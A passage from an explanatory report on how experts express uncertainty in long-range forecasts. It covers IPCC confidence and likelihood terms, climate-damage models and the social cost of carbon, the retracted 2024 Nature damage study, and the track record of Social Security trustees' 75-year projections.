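| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Some of the answers counted as wrong may be sensible. An expert who reads "likely" with medium confidence as 55 to 85% has allowed for weaker evidence, and the guidance note doesn't explain how else to do so. But half the answers were wrong even for "likely" with high confidence, where experts had much less reason to make this allowance.

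Answers also differed by discipline. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The 81% comes from only 16 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Social scientists had a more basic complaint that probability does not suit many of their findings. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

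The survey also suggests that authors use confidence levels when they should not. Under the guidance, authors should report only the ratings for evidence and agreement when evidence is limited and agreement is low. Only 12% of the experts whom Kause and colleagues asked about that combination declined to give a confidence level.

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, found related problems by counting confidence and likelihood terms in three IPCC special reports and interviewing report authors. Confidence terms had become considerably more common in earlier reports, and the special reports continued the trend. Some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable. Others used confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate, which is closer to what the guidance intends.

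### A proposed repair

These studies support a long-standing objection that the guidance never defines how confidence should affect a probability. Training authors to remember the percentages would not fix this, because even authors who know both scales have no rule for combining them.

In 2018 the philosophers Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill suggested that IPCC authors report several probability ranges for the same finding, each with its own level of confidence. Given the same evidence, a wider range deserves more confidence because it is less likely to be wrong. To use invented numbers, authors might have medium confidence that the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C is at most 5%, and high confidence that it is at most 12%. Users could then choose a figure according to what is at stake. Someone planning a car park near the coast might use 5%, while someone protecting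 a nuclear power station might insist on the high-confidence figure of 12%.

Kause and colleagues think this idea conflicts with their survey results, because experts gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. But the two may be compatible, because Helgeson, Bradley and Hill hold the evidence fixed and ask how wide a range must be to justify high confidence, whereas the survey held the phrase fixed. Experts who widened the range may have been doing informally what the proposal would make explicit.

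The proposal would give planners numbers they can use in calculations. It would also require authors to agree on several ranges for each finding, and it would not settle how much evidence "high confidence" requires. The IPCC did not adopt it for the sixth report.

### Whether consensus makes findings too cautious

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". A process that needs broad agreement could strengthen this tendency, because participants who doubt an alarming result can hold out for weaker wording.

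The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this left out possible faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which the IPCC did not think it could quantify. The report stated the omission, but the numbers were easier to remember than the caveat. The next report included more of the ice-sheet contribution and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres for a similar period.

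Governments may add to the pressure. At the March 2026 session, Saudi Arabia, supported by India, asked to delete an annex on a workshop about climate tipping points, according to IISD's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). The chair, Jim Skea, replied that deleting it would reduce transparency, and the meeting moved on without formally taking note of the progress report containing the annex. The dispute concerned the kind of extreme risk that critics believe the IPCC plays down, though it did not change any scientific finding. Such pressure probably varies by subject. Hermansen (2026), in *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings*, compared two topics from the sixth report and found that governments' involvement in approval meetings differed between them.

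The main reply is that the IPCC's errors do not all go in the same direction. The glacier claim was greatly exaggerated. In 2017, Hausfather compared the central temperature projections of the first four reports with observations. He found that the first and fourth had projected 17% and 8% too much warming, while the second and third had projected 28% and 14% too little. The IPCC can also mention an extreme outcome without calling it probable. For example, the sixth report states, with low confidence, that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out under very high emissions.

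The charge of excessive caution is therefore weak for average temperature and stronger for poorly understood extremes, where authors may leave out a process because they cannot agree on a number. A group may also converge too early and give a range that is too narrow at both ends.

### The 2026 workshop on methods

Choosing studies more systematically might reduce some of these problems. The sixth report cited about 60,000 references, and its ratings of evidence and agreement depended partly on which studies its authors selected. In a systematic review, researchers fix their search terms and selection rules in advance, so that others can check whether the choice of studies favoured one answer.

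The IPCC held a workshop on methods of assessment at the University of Reading on 10–12 February 2026. It aimed to recommend how authors could use systematic reviews, AI and evaluations of past policies, and what precautions they would need. The IPCC's proposal (2025) had tentatively set the workshop for October 2025, before the seventh report's authors first met, but it took place two months after that meeting.

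The IPCC workshop on methods of assessment produced recommendations, according to the University of Reading's *IPCC Workshops Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and Methods of Assessment Impact report*. The IPCC does not appear to have published them, though it released the report of a sister workshop on Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge in June. That report, IPCC (2026), carries a notice that governments have not endorsed its conclusions, so even published recommendations would not bind authors.

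Changing the formal rules is harder still. The procedures are due for a review, and AI is one of twelve suggested topics, but IISD reports that governments postponed the review in March without setting a date. Meanwhile, Working Group II has appointed an AI officer and is helping to prepare guidance for authors of a special report on cities.

Governments have not agreed when the seventh report should appear either. Many want all three volumes ready for a UN review of climate action in 2028, but others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the volumes on impacts and emissions cuts to come later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes October's meeting as the sixth in a row to end without a timeline. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed a budget for 2027 in early December but deferred the timeline again.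 Skea had warned that the volumes could be ready for the 2028 review only if governments decided by the end of 2026.

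## Models of climate damage and the charge that assumptions decide the result

Climate sensitivity and future emissions determine how warm the planet gets. A government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions also needs to know what that warming would cost. Economists estimate this with integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. The best-known result is the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of CO2. Much of that damage lies a century or more ahead, and critics argue that the estimate depends mainly on the modeller's choice of assumptions.

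### How DICE works

William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, developed the Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy model (DICE) in the early 1990s. It repeats these steps for each period of a few years:

1. Capital, labour and technology determine world output.
2. Output determines emissions, given how much CO2 the economy emits per dollar and how much of it policy prevents.
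3. Emissions add CO2 to the air, which raises the temperature.
4. A "damage function" converts the temperature into a percentage loss of output.
5. After paying for the damage and for emissions cuts, people consume part of what is left and invest the rest, which becomes capital for the next period.

To find the social cost of carbon, a modeller runs DICE twice, with slightly higher emissions in one year of the second run. Every later year in that run is a little warmer and poorer. The modeller converts each year's loss to its value today, adds up the losses and divides the total by the extra tons emitted. DICE can also search for the emissions path that best balances climate damage against the cost of preventing it.

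### The damage function

Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published the latest major version, DICE-2023, in 2024. If *T* is warming in degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level, its damage function is:

share of output lost = 0.003467 × *T*²

This gives a loss of 3.1% at 3°C and 12.5% at 6°C. Barrage and Nordhaus reached the 3.1% by adding 1.6 percentage points from published damage studies, 1 point from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 points as their own allowance for effects the studies had left out.

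Squaring the temperature is also a choice. In 2012 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a function that rises much faster at high temperatures:

share of output lost = 1 − 1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)^6.754)

He chose the parameters of his function so that the world would lose half its output at 6°C of warming. The table compares his function with DICE and with a hypothetical version of DICE that uses the cube of temperature but keeps the same loss at 3°C.

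| Warming | DICE-2023 | Cubic version | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3°C | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

At 1.3°C, roughly the warming so far, the damage functions differ by about 0.3% of output, which is very hard to detect in economic data. At 6°C, the largest estimated loss is four times the smallest. We therefore can't use observations to date to decide which function to use for the temperatures that worry people most.

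### Discounting

Economists give future losses less weight than present ones by applying a discount rate. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $226 today at a rate of 1.5%, $52 at 3% and $8 at 5%.

The usual way to choose the rate is a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*R* = δ + η*g*

Here *R* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term δ is how much less we value people's welfare just because they live later. The term η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants will be richer than we are, an extra dollar will matter less to them, so a higher *g* or η raises the rate.

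Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the UK government, set δ close to zero because he thought it wrong to value people less for being born later. He set η at 1. In 2008, Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2 to match the returns investors receive in markets. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Stern's discount rate is 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is then worth $138 today at Stern's rate and less than $5 at Nordhaus's.

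Better climate data would not settle this disagreement, because δ is partly an ethical choice. The growth rate is a factual matter, but estimating it requires a forecast for the next century.

### Pindyck's charge

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck made the best-known attack on these models in *Climate Change Policy* (2013), calling them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis".

Pindyck first complains that modellers can choose important inputs almost freely. Stern's analysis implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton, while Nordhaus's implied about $20 or less. Pindyck argues that if they had exchanged assumptions, each would have reached roughly the other's answer. He makes a similar complaint about climate sensitivity, though the IPCC has since narrowed its estimated range considerably.

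Pindyck criticizes the damage function most harshly. He thinks economists have neither theory nor adequate data for it. Modellers usually choose numbers that give modest losses at 2 to 4°C of warming, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus, for example, supported his choice with an IPCC statement that 4°C could cost 1 to 5% of output. The IPCC had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models, so the support was partly circular.

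Even the basic form of the damage function is in doubt. In DICE, warming mainly lowers the level of output in a given year. Pindyck cites evidence that it lowers the growth rate instead, which has a much larger effect over time. If warming cuts annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, output after 100 years is about 9% lower.

Pindyck also objects that the models can't be used to assess catastrophe, which may be the main reason to cut emissions. A 5% chance of losing half of world output adds 2.5% of output to the expected loss, almost as much as the entire loss DICE estimates for 3°C of warming. But modellers fit their damage functions to small losses at moderate temperatures, and Pindyck considers it meaningless to use the same functions at 5°C or 7°C.

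Finally, Pindyck argues that the models create a false impression of precision. A policymaker who sees a computer model with many equations may not realise that some of them are guesses. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) rejects the common remedy of assigning a probability distribution to each uncertain number and running the model thousands of times. This does not help if the distributions are guesses too, or if the equation has the wrong form. For example, varying the DICE coefficient within a narrow range would not produce Weitzman's 50% loss at 6°C.

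Despite these criticisms, Pindyck does not oppose climate policy. He compares emissions cuts to insurance. Instead of using complex models, he would ask economists and climate scientists for the plausible probabilities and sizes of a catastrophe, much as analysts did for nuclear war during the Cold War.

### Three replies

A reply in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, called the critique "much ado about nothing". It argued that anyone can see the models' simplifications, and that some damage estimates draw on detailed studies of farming and other sectors. On this view, leaving out most catastrophic damage is acceptable as long as users know about it. The reply also noted that the US government publishes results for several discount rates.

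This is a fair answer to the charge of hidden assumptions, at least for expert readers. It is less convincing on damage at high temperatures. The sector studies mostly measure the effects of small changes in weather over short periods, so a modeller using them still has to guess how much damage 5°C of warming would do.

*Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) starts with why regulators need a value for CO2 emissions. An agency comparing the costs and benefits of a fuel-economy rule has to value the CO2 the rule prevents, because leaving it out amounts to using zero. In 2008 a US appeals court rejected a rule that had left it out, saying the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies then produced their own figures. That year the highway safety agency proposed $7 a ton and later $2 and $33, while the Environmental Protection Agency used values from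 $1 to $68.

Metcalf and Stock accept that damage functions, catastrophes and discounting will remain uncertain. They still prefer a common figure from a process that outsiders can inspect and update, and they expect new research to improve the damage estimates. This is a strong argument for having an official number, but it isn't evidence that the number is accurate. Pindyck's panel of experts could also produce an official number.

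Stern and Stiglitz (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures*, argue that the standard models are biased toward too little action because they leave out extreme risks and the greater harm to poor people, and overestimate the cost of cutting emissions. They note that Nordhaus had described warming of around 4°C as optimal, a level many climate scientists consider catastrophic. DICE-2023 puts the optimum for 2100 below 3°C, which shows how much revising the inputs can change the result.

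Stern and Stiglitz propose starting from the international target of 1.5 to 2°C and finding the carbon price needed to reach it. They suggest about $100 a ton in 2030, twice the roughly $50 that US government estimates implied at the time. Their method avoids adding up damage over centuries, but someone must still judge whether that target is right. It also lets governments see within a few years whether a carbon price is cutting emissions quickly enough.

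### The official US figure

A working group of US agencies produced the first official estimate in 2010. According to Metcalf and Stock, it used three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, with five scenarios for the economy and emissions. The group ran each combination of model and scenario with 10,000 values of climate sensitivity. It then averaged the resulting 150,000 runs for each discount rate, giving equal weight to each model and scenario.

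After updates to the models, the 2016 estimates for a ton emitted in 2020 were $12 at a 5% discount rate, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%, in 2007 dollars. To represent unusually bad outcomes, the group also published a figure of $123, which 5% of the runs at the 3% rate exceeded. Testing three discount rates made their influence obvious. FUND consistently gave lower damage estimates than the other models, but the group didn't explain why. Climate modellers would have investigated such a gap.

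In January 2017 the US National Academies recommended rebuilding the estimate in four separate parts: population and the economy, climate, damage, and discounting. Specialists could examine and replace each part without rebuilding the rest. The Academies also recommended tying the discount rate to economic growth through a Ramsey-type formula and updating the estimate about every five years.

Two months later President Trump disbanded the working group. His administration counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7%, which cut the figure to between about $1 and $7. President Biden restored the group in 2021 and set an interim value of $51.

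The EPA put much of the Academies' advice into practice in 2023. It used a new climate model, three newer sources of damage estimates, and probabilistic projections of growth and emissions. Its central estimate was $190 a ton at a near-term discount rate of 2%. At 2.5%, its estimate was $120, compared with $76 in the interim figures at the same rate. The new models and data raised the estimate by about 58%, and lowering the discount rate by half a percentage point raised it by another 58%. The comparison is rough because the EPA's discount rate varies with economic growth.

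The Academies' review improved the science and made each choice easier to find, but the result still depended heavily on a value judgement. Trump disbanded the working group again in January 2025 and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas damage unless a law required it. The United States has had no official figure for general use since then.

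### The $38 trillion study

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that seemed to answer Pindyck's complaint about missing data. They compared past economic growth with temperature and rainfall in regions within countries, averaging about 20 per country. Their model allowed one year's weather to affect growth for up to ten years.

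Kotz and his co-authors projected that average income would be 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without further climate change. The damage would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049, with a likely range of $19 trillion to $59 trillion. If emissions stayed high, the income loss would reach 62% by 2100, about three times what similar studies had found.

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to examine climate risks. It built the study's damage function into its next set of scenarios, and NGFS (2024) reported that estimated losses had "significantly increased" as a result. According to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, the change raised the estimated end-of-century loss at 3°C from 7–14% to around 30%.

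In August 2025 *Nature* published *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, a critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang. They had rerun the analysis leaving out one country at a time, the Daily Herald reported. Removing almost any country made little difference, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to 23% and the loss for 2050 from 19% to 6%, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

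The data showed the Uzbek economy shrinking by about 90% in 2000, which never happened. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the mistake to the figures for 1995–99, which someone had converted with market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the change of source looked like a collapse.

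One small country could distort the result because the standard statistical method minimises squared errors. One miss of 90 percentage points counts as much as 324 misses of 5 points, so a few extreme values can strongly influence the estimated effect of weather.

### Twenty regions that behave like one or two

A week after the first critique, *Nature* published a second, Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*. Schötz examined the part of each region's growth that the statistical model could not explain. For regions in the same country, these unexplained parts had an average correlation of 0.65, which isn't surprising because such regions share a government, a currency and many customers. But Kotz and his co-authors had calculated their margins of error as if the regions were independent.

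By the formula for correlated evidence, 20 items with a correlation of 0.65 provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The formula is a rough guide for a regression, but it shows why splitting countries into regions added much less information than the number of observations suggested. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, the margins of error grew so much that the high- and low-emission scenarios no longer differed reliably before 2100, whereas in the original study they did so from 2049.

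### The revision and the retraction

Kotz and his co-authors corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned a change of data source, added a control for long-term trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. They released the new analysis in August 2025, before peer review.

| Result for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of income | 19% | 17% |
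| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The dollar figures come from the Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), which maintains that the core findings still hold. The central estimate barely changed. But removing Uzbekistan from the original model had given 6%, so two reasonable responses to the same bad data produced estimates that differed almost threefold. The revised model is less sensitive to removing Uzbekistan, and the institute says the results without it stay within the main range of uncertainty.

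Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection. In a statement from the Potsdam Institute (2025), the authors said they chose the 500-kilometre limit because they found that correlation fades with distance. Schötz's figures suggest that national borders matter more. Regions of the same country have an average correlation of 0.66 even when over 1,000 kilometres apart, while regions of different countries average only 0.17 when less than 1,000 kilometres apart. Both findings can be true, since most distant pairs of regions are in different countries. The 500-kilometre limit would still miss strong links within large countries such as China and the United States. The authors say they also grouped regions by country to calculate ranges without a distance limit.

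*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025. They said they would submit a new version for peer review but gave no date. A year later, no peer-reviewed replacement appears to have been published.

The NGFS had put a warning on its website in August 2025, after the critiques appeared (NGFS, 2025). On the day of the retraction, it told users to consider the news when applying its scenarios. It also announced a new scientific advisory committee and promised a different method for the next scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

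### Which checks worked

Peer reviewers missed the error, although the Potsdam Institute says their review covered the data as well as the paper. The central banks' network, which had published a list of the damage function's limitations, also missed it. The researchers issued a correction in July 2024 for numbers printed in the wrong units, but did not find the larger problem. The result was three times as high as similar estimates, which was a reason to look more closely but did not prove a mistake, since a better method might also give a different answer.

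Outside researchers found the problems using the published data and code. Leaving out one country at a time is a simple sensitivity test, but it differs from the tests economists usually run on the social cost of carbon. Varying the discount rate or climate sensitivity would not have exposed a false collapse in Uzbekistan, and averaging several damage models would have helped only if some of them used different data.

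The correction was slow: the critiques appeared 16 months after publication, and the retraction followed four months later. Pielke (2025) alleges in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that *Nature* had known of serious flaws for more than 18 months. By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the study 168 times.

The episode offers some support to both Pindyck's supporters and his critics. A damage function estimated from real data still depended on five years of figures from one country. But the data were public, so others could find the mistake and measure its effect, which they could not have done with a coefficient that a modeller had simply chosen.

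An older version of the regional dataset that had the bad Uzbekistan entry showed output per person in Madrid falling by almost 90% in 1995, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026) describe this error in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels* and apply a stricter test to the whole approach. They cleaned data for 203 countries and checked how well more than 700 climate measures predicted economic growth in observations not used to fit the model.

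Average temperature, the measure most such studies rely on, had almost no predictive power. A measure of extreme humidity did best but also predicted little. Metcalf and Stock had hoped that research of this kind would produce better damage functions, and these results suggest that national growth figures alone may not be enough. The results don't show that warming is harmless, because small yearly changes in weather may have effects too weak to detect in noisy economic data, and such changes reveal little about the effects of higher seas or several degrees of lasting warming.

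## Economic projections over 75 years and more

The value of future climate damage depends partly on how rich people will be a century from now. The trustees of US Social Security need a forecast almost as long to judge whether the system can keep paying pensions. They have published 75-year projections since 1965, so researchers can compare many of their past figures with what happened, but the first of those projections won't reach its final year until about 2040.

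### What goes into the projection

Social Security pays most of its benefits from taxes on current workers, so the trustees measure its cost as a share of taxable earnings:

cost rate = (beneficiaries / workers) × (average benefit / average taxable earnings)

For 2026 the Social Security Trustees expect 71 million beneficiaries, 185 million workers and a cost rate of 15.4%, which implies an average benefit of about 40% of average taxable earnings. They project a cost rate of 20.5% in 2085. If benefits kept the same relation to earnings, the number of workers per beneficiary would fall from 2.6 to about 2.0.

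Fertility, mortality and immigration determine the first ratio, and productivity mainly affects the second. Faster productivity growth raises wages, and therefore tax revenue, almost at once. Benefits catch up later, because each new retiree's pension depends on past wages.

Small differences in these inputs compound. Growth of 2% a year multiplies output by 4.4 over 75 years, while growth of 1% multiplies it by only 2.1. If women have 1.75 children on average instead of 1.90, the first generation is about 8% smaller than it would have been and the third is about 22% smaller, ignoring immigration. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) attributes 0.35 points of the year's 0.60-point rise in the deficit to lower birth rates.

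Mortality assumptions affect Social Security projections less than one might expect. Meyerson (2015), in *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*, cites a test in which the trustees assumed that death rates would fall about 50% faster over the long run. This raised projected spending over 75 years by about 3% and moved the projected exhaustion of the reserves one year earlier.

### Scenarios and simulations

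The trustees publish a best estimate, called the intermediate scenario, along with a low-cost and a high-cost scenario. The low-cost scenario combines more births, slower gains in life expectancy and faster wage growth, and the high-cost scenario does the opposite. In the 2014 report, the reserves ran out in 2033 under the intermediate assumptions, in 2028 under the high-cost ones, and never under the low-cost ones.

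These scenarios have no stated probabilities, so since 2003 the reports have also described simulations in which the inputs vary at random, based on how much they varied in the past. Huston (2023), in *Social Security*, describes 5,000 runs from that year's report. The reserves ran out between 2031 and 2040 in 95% of them. This range is much narrower than the one between the low- and high-cost scenarios, partly because the inputs are unlikely to all turn out favourably, or all unfavourably, at once. But the simulations assume that the future will vary much as the past did, and Meyerson notes that they leave out some sources of uncertainty.

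### Certification and outside panels

The law requires Social Security's chief actuary to certify each Trustees' report. The 2026 report includes the actuary's opinion that the methods are generally accepted in the profession and the assumptions are "reasonable". In *Social Security's Solvency Challenge*, Goss (2016), then chief actuary, told Congress that no opinion had ever needed to call an assumption or method unreasonable. The actuary's office also proposes the assumptions and runs the models, so the opinion is weak evidence of independent scrutiny.

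Technical panels of economists, actuaries and demographers review the methods every four years and give more independent advice. The trustees, most of whom are senior government officials, can reject that advice. An accounting firm has also audited the projections since 2006.

Goss defended changing assumptions slowly, because new trends often reverse. The 2015 panel, for example, wanted the trustees to assume that death rates would fall faster. The trustees declined, and the panel's chair, Alicia Munnell, later said she was glad they had.

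Changing assumptions slowly worked less well for fertility. In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress independent budget analysis, lowered its long-run assumption to 1.9 children per woman, while the trustees kept 2.0. Goss thought the recent fall in births might be temporary, because surveys showed that women still intended to have more than two children on average. The trustees have since lowered their assumption below 1.9.

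The yearly breakdown in *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) shows that most of the net change from demographic revisions since 1983 came in 2026. Revisions from 1983 to 2025 almost cancelled out, adding a net 0.07 points to the deficit, while the 2026 revisions added 0.44 points.

### Errors that leaned one way

Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, compared past reports with outcomes. Until about 2000, financial forecasts one to ten years ahead were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. After that, they increasingly overstated the programme's financial health.

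The reports also understated how long people would live. Kashin and his co-authors treated the low- and high-cost scenarios as the ends of an uncertainty range, and checked 29 such ranges for male life expectancy at 65 in 2010. Only one contained the true value. The trustees never assigned probabilities to the scenarios, so this isn't a strict test of calibration. But they had called costs outside the range "unlikely", and one success in 29 is hard to reconcile with that.

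According to Kashin and his co-authors, the agency had never published a systematic evaluation of its forecasts and did not release enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. They also warned that 42% of its assessments of proposed reforms since 2000 showed effects smaller than the agency's average forecasting error. This is less damaging than it looks, because the actuaries assess a reform by comparing projections with and without it, so an error common to both can largely cancel out.

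The Social Security Administration's actuaries replied that near-term mortality projections mostly extend recent trends, and so go wrong when the trend changes. Death rates among people aged 65 and over have fallen at very uneven speeds:

| Period | Average fall in the death rate per year |
|---|---|
| 1954–1968 | 0.02% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.86% |
| 1982–1999 | 0.25% |
| 1999–2010 | 1.62% |

Forecasters working around 2000 had just seen almost two decades of slow improvement, which explains why they missed the acceleration. But the same history was a good reason to make their ranges wide, so it doesn't excuse the narrow ones they gave.

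The actuaries also objected to the data. In the database that Kashin's team used, life expectancy at 65 rose by 0.4 years more from 1982 to 2010 than in the Medicare records behind the official projections. But the team had repeated its analysis with the agency's data and found no important differences.

Charles Blahous, then one of the two trustees who represented the public, accepted most of the critics' facts. In *The Social Security Trustees' Respectable Projection Record (Part 1)*, he attributed most of the financial error to the recession that began in December 2007. He argued that spending stayed close to the projections while revenue fell far short. His argument is compatible with the errors in the cost rate, because that rate rises when taxable earnings fall, even if spending matches the forecast. The recession also affected many successive forecasts, so their errors are correlated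 and do not count as separate failures.

The recession explains much less of the error in life expectancy, which began earlier. Death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises, and Kashin and his co-authors estimated that the recession could have lowered them by about 2.3%. The life expectancy errors for 2010 were equivalent to errors in death rates of 5.2% for men and 7.6% for women.

Blahous had a better answer to the complaint that the trustees ignored their technical panels, which was that taking all of the panels' advice would not have improved the trustees' forecasting record. Three successive panels had recommended assuming longer lives, which would have raised projected costs, but all three had also recommended assuming faster wage growth, which would have made the finances look better just before they deteriorated.

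### How far ahead the record goes

The critics wanted the agency to score its own forecasts every year. The economist Mark Warshawsky pointed out that most pension plans periodically trace the gap between projected and actual results to individual assumptions, but Social Security did not.

Huston, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, later measured the trustees' errors at different horizons, using the reports from 1983 onwards. These are his figures for the cost rate:

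| Years ahead | Forecasts available | Average error, as a share of the actual cost rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 36 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 31 | 7.2% |
| 15 | 14 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 9 | 8.0% |
| 25 | 6 | 13.3% |
| 38 | 1 | 11.1% |

The error is smaller at 15 years than at ten, but the 15-year forecasts are fewer and cover a different mix of years, so the smaller error does not mean that the trustees forecast more accurately at the longer horizon.

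Modest errors in yearly costs can add up to large errors in Social Security's reserves. In projections made 15 years ahead, the ratio of reserves to annual cost was off by about 40% on average. According to the Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund*, the actuaries projected in 1983 that the reserves would grow until 2045. The reserves have been shrinking since 2021.

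The 75-year deficit is harder to score. In 1983 the trustees projected a surplus of 0.02% of taxable payroll, and they now project a deficit of 4.42%, but only part of that change is forecasting error. Each new report drops a year from the start of the period and adds one at the end, when annual deficits are large. Chu and Burkhalter attribute 56% of the change to this shift in the period, which would have increased the deficit even if every assumption had proved correct.

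The CBO evaluates its own economic forecasts. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2025) covers forecasts dating back as far as 1976 and compares them with those of the administration and private forecasters. An earlier edition, Congressional Budget Office (2023), measured the average of the errors, which shows any lean in one direction, as well as their size and spread.

The Congressional Budget Office also checks its budget projections against actual results. Its June 2024 projection overestimated the 2025 deficit by 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average error of 1.1% for past projections (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). Excluding customs duties, which rose sharply with new tariffs, the error was 0.3%.

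This is the kind of openness the critics wanted, but the economic record covers only the first two and five years of each forecast. The CBO also makes 75-year projections for Social Security, and their long-run accuracy is no better established than that of the trustees' projections. The CBO's projected deficit was about half the trustees' figure in 2004 but nearly double it by 2016, at 4.70% of payroll against 2.66%.

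Goss tried to explain the 2016 gap by working out what the trustees' model would have shown with the CBO's assumptions. About a quarter of the gap remained unexplained, and he suspected it came from differences in method. Climate modellers can identify such differences more easily because they run common experiments on all their models.

### Two ways to state uncertainty about a century of growth

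In its economic outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects US growth to average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Projections to 2100 need a way to express how little anyone knows about the decades after 2036.

One way to estimate long-run growth is to ask experts. In 2018 the economists Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a survey in which specialists gave a range of possible growth rates as well as a central forecast. The study's main estimate was that global output per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, this implies an 80% chance that growth will average between 0.7% and 3.5% a year. At those rates, output per person in 2100 would be about 2 to 22 times its 2010 level.

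The other way to set the range is to base it on past variation. Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson built a statistical model of output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It separates movements that countries share from those specific to one country or group, estimates how quickly poorer countries catch up, and simulates the next 100 years. Pooling the countries narrows the ranges, but they remain very wide.

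A simplified calculation shows why a century of data doesn't help more. Suppose annual growth varies independently around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A forecaster with 118 years of data has to allow for error in the estimated average and for luck over the next 100 years. The standard deviation of the forecast is then:

4 × √(1/118 + 1/100) ≈ 0.54 points

That gives an 80% range of about 0.7 points on either side of the central forecast, half as wide as the experts' range. The model by Müller, Stock and Watson also allows the underlying growth rate to drift, which adds to the uncertainty.

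Experts can allow for events that have never happened, though they may share the same blind spots. A statistical model is easier to reproduce, but it has no information about kinds of change absent from its data. The growth projections behind the EPA's 2023 social cost of carbon combined both methods, using a later expert survey to adjust the statistical model's results.

Artificial intelligence could cause a break of this kind if it permanently changed the growth rate. The highlights of the trustees' 2026 report don't mention it. The trustees did raise assumed productivity growth for 2025–35 by 0.05 percentage points a year, which would leave output per hour about 0.5% higher after ten years. An extra full percentage point a year would leave it about 10% higher.

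Faster economic growth would not necessarily improve Social Security's finances proportionately, because the programme's revenue comes mainly from taxes on wages. In 2025 the Social Security Trustees lowered their long-run assumption for labour's share of GDP, which worsened the programme's projected balance. If a technology raised output but reduced that share further, the higher output would help the programme's finances and the lower share would hurt them.

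### What short forecasts can test

The trustees' best-known forecast, the year the reserves run out, has stayed between 2033 and 2035 in each of the last 15 reports, according to the Social Security Administration (2026). The 75-year deficit has more than doubled since 2010.

Future births heavily affect the deficit to 2100 but hardly change the depletion date, because almost everyone who will draw a pension or pay substantial payroll taxes before 2034 is already alive. A child born in 2026 will pay little payroll tax before the mid-2040s, so a forecaster could predict costs well for ten years while using a badly wrong fertility assumption.

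Scoring the fertility assumption itself gives an earlier warning. The trustees' 2010 report overestimated that year's fertility rate by 0.15 children per woman, or about 315,000 births, partly because its latest birth data were four years old. Kashin and his co-authors found that forecasts of the 2010 rate became less accurate as 2010 approached. The trustees later revised the assumption in the direction these errors suggested, but the errors alone could not show whether the fall in births was temporary.

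## Probability words and analytic standards in intelligence

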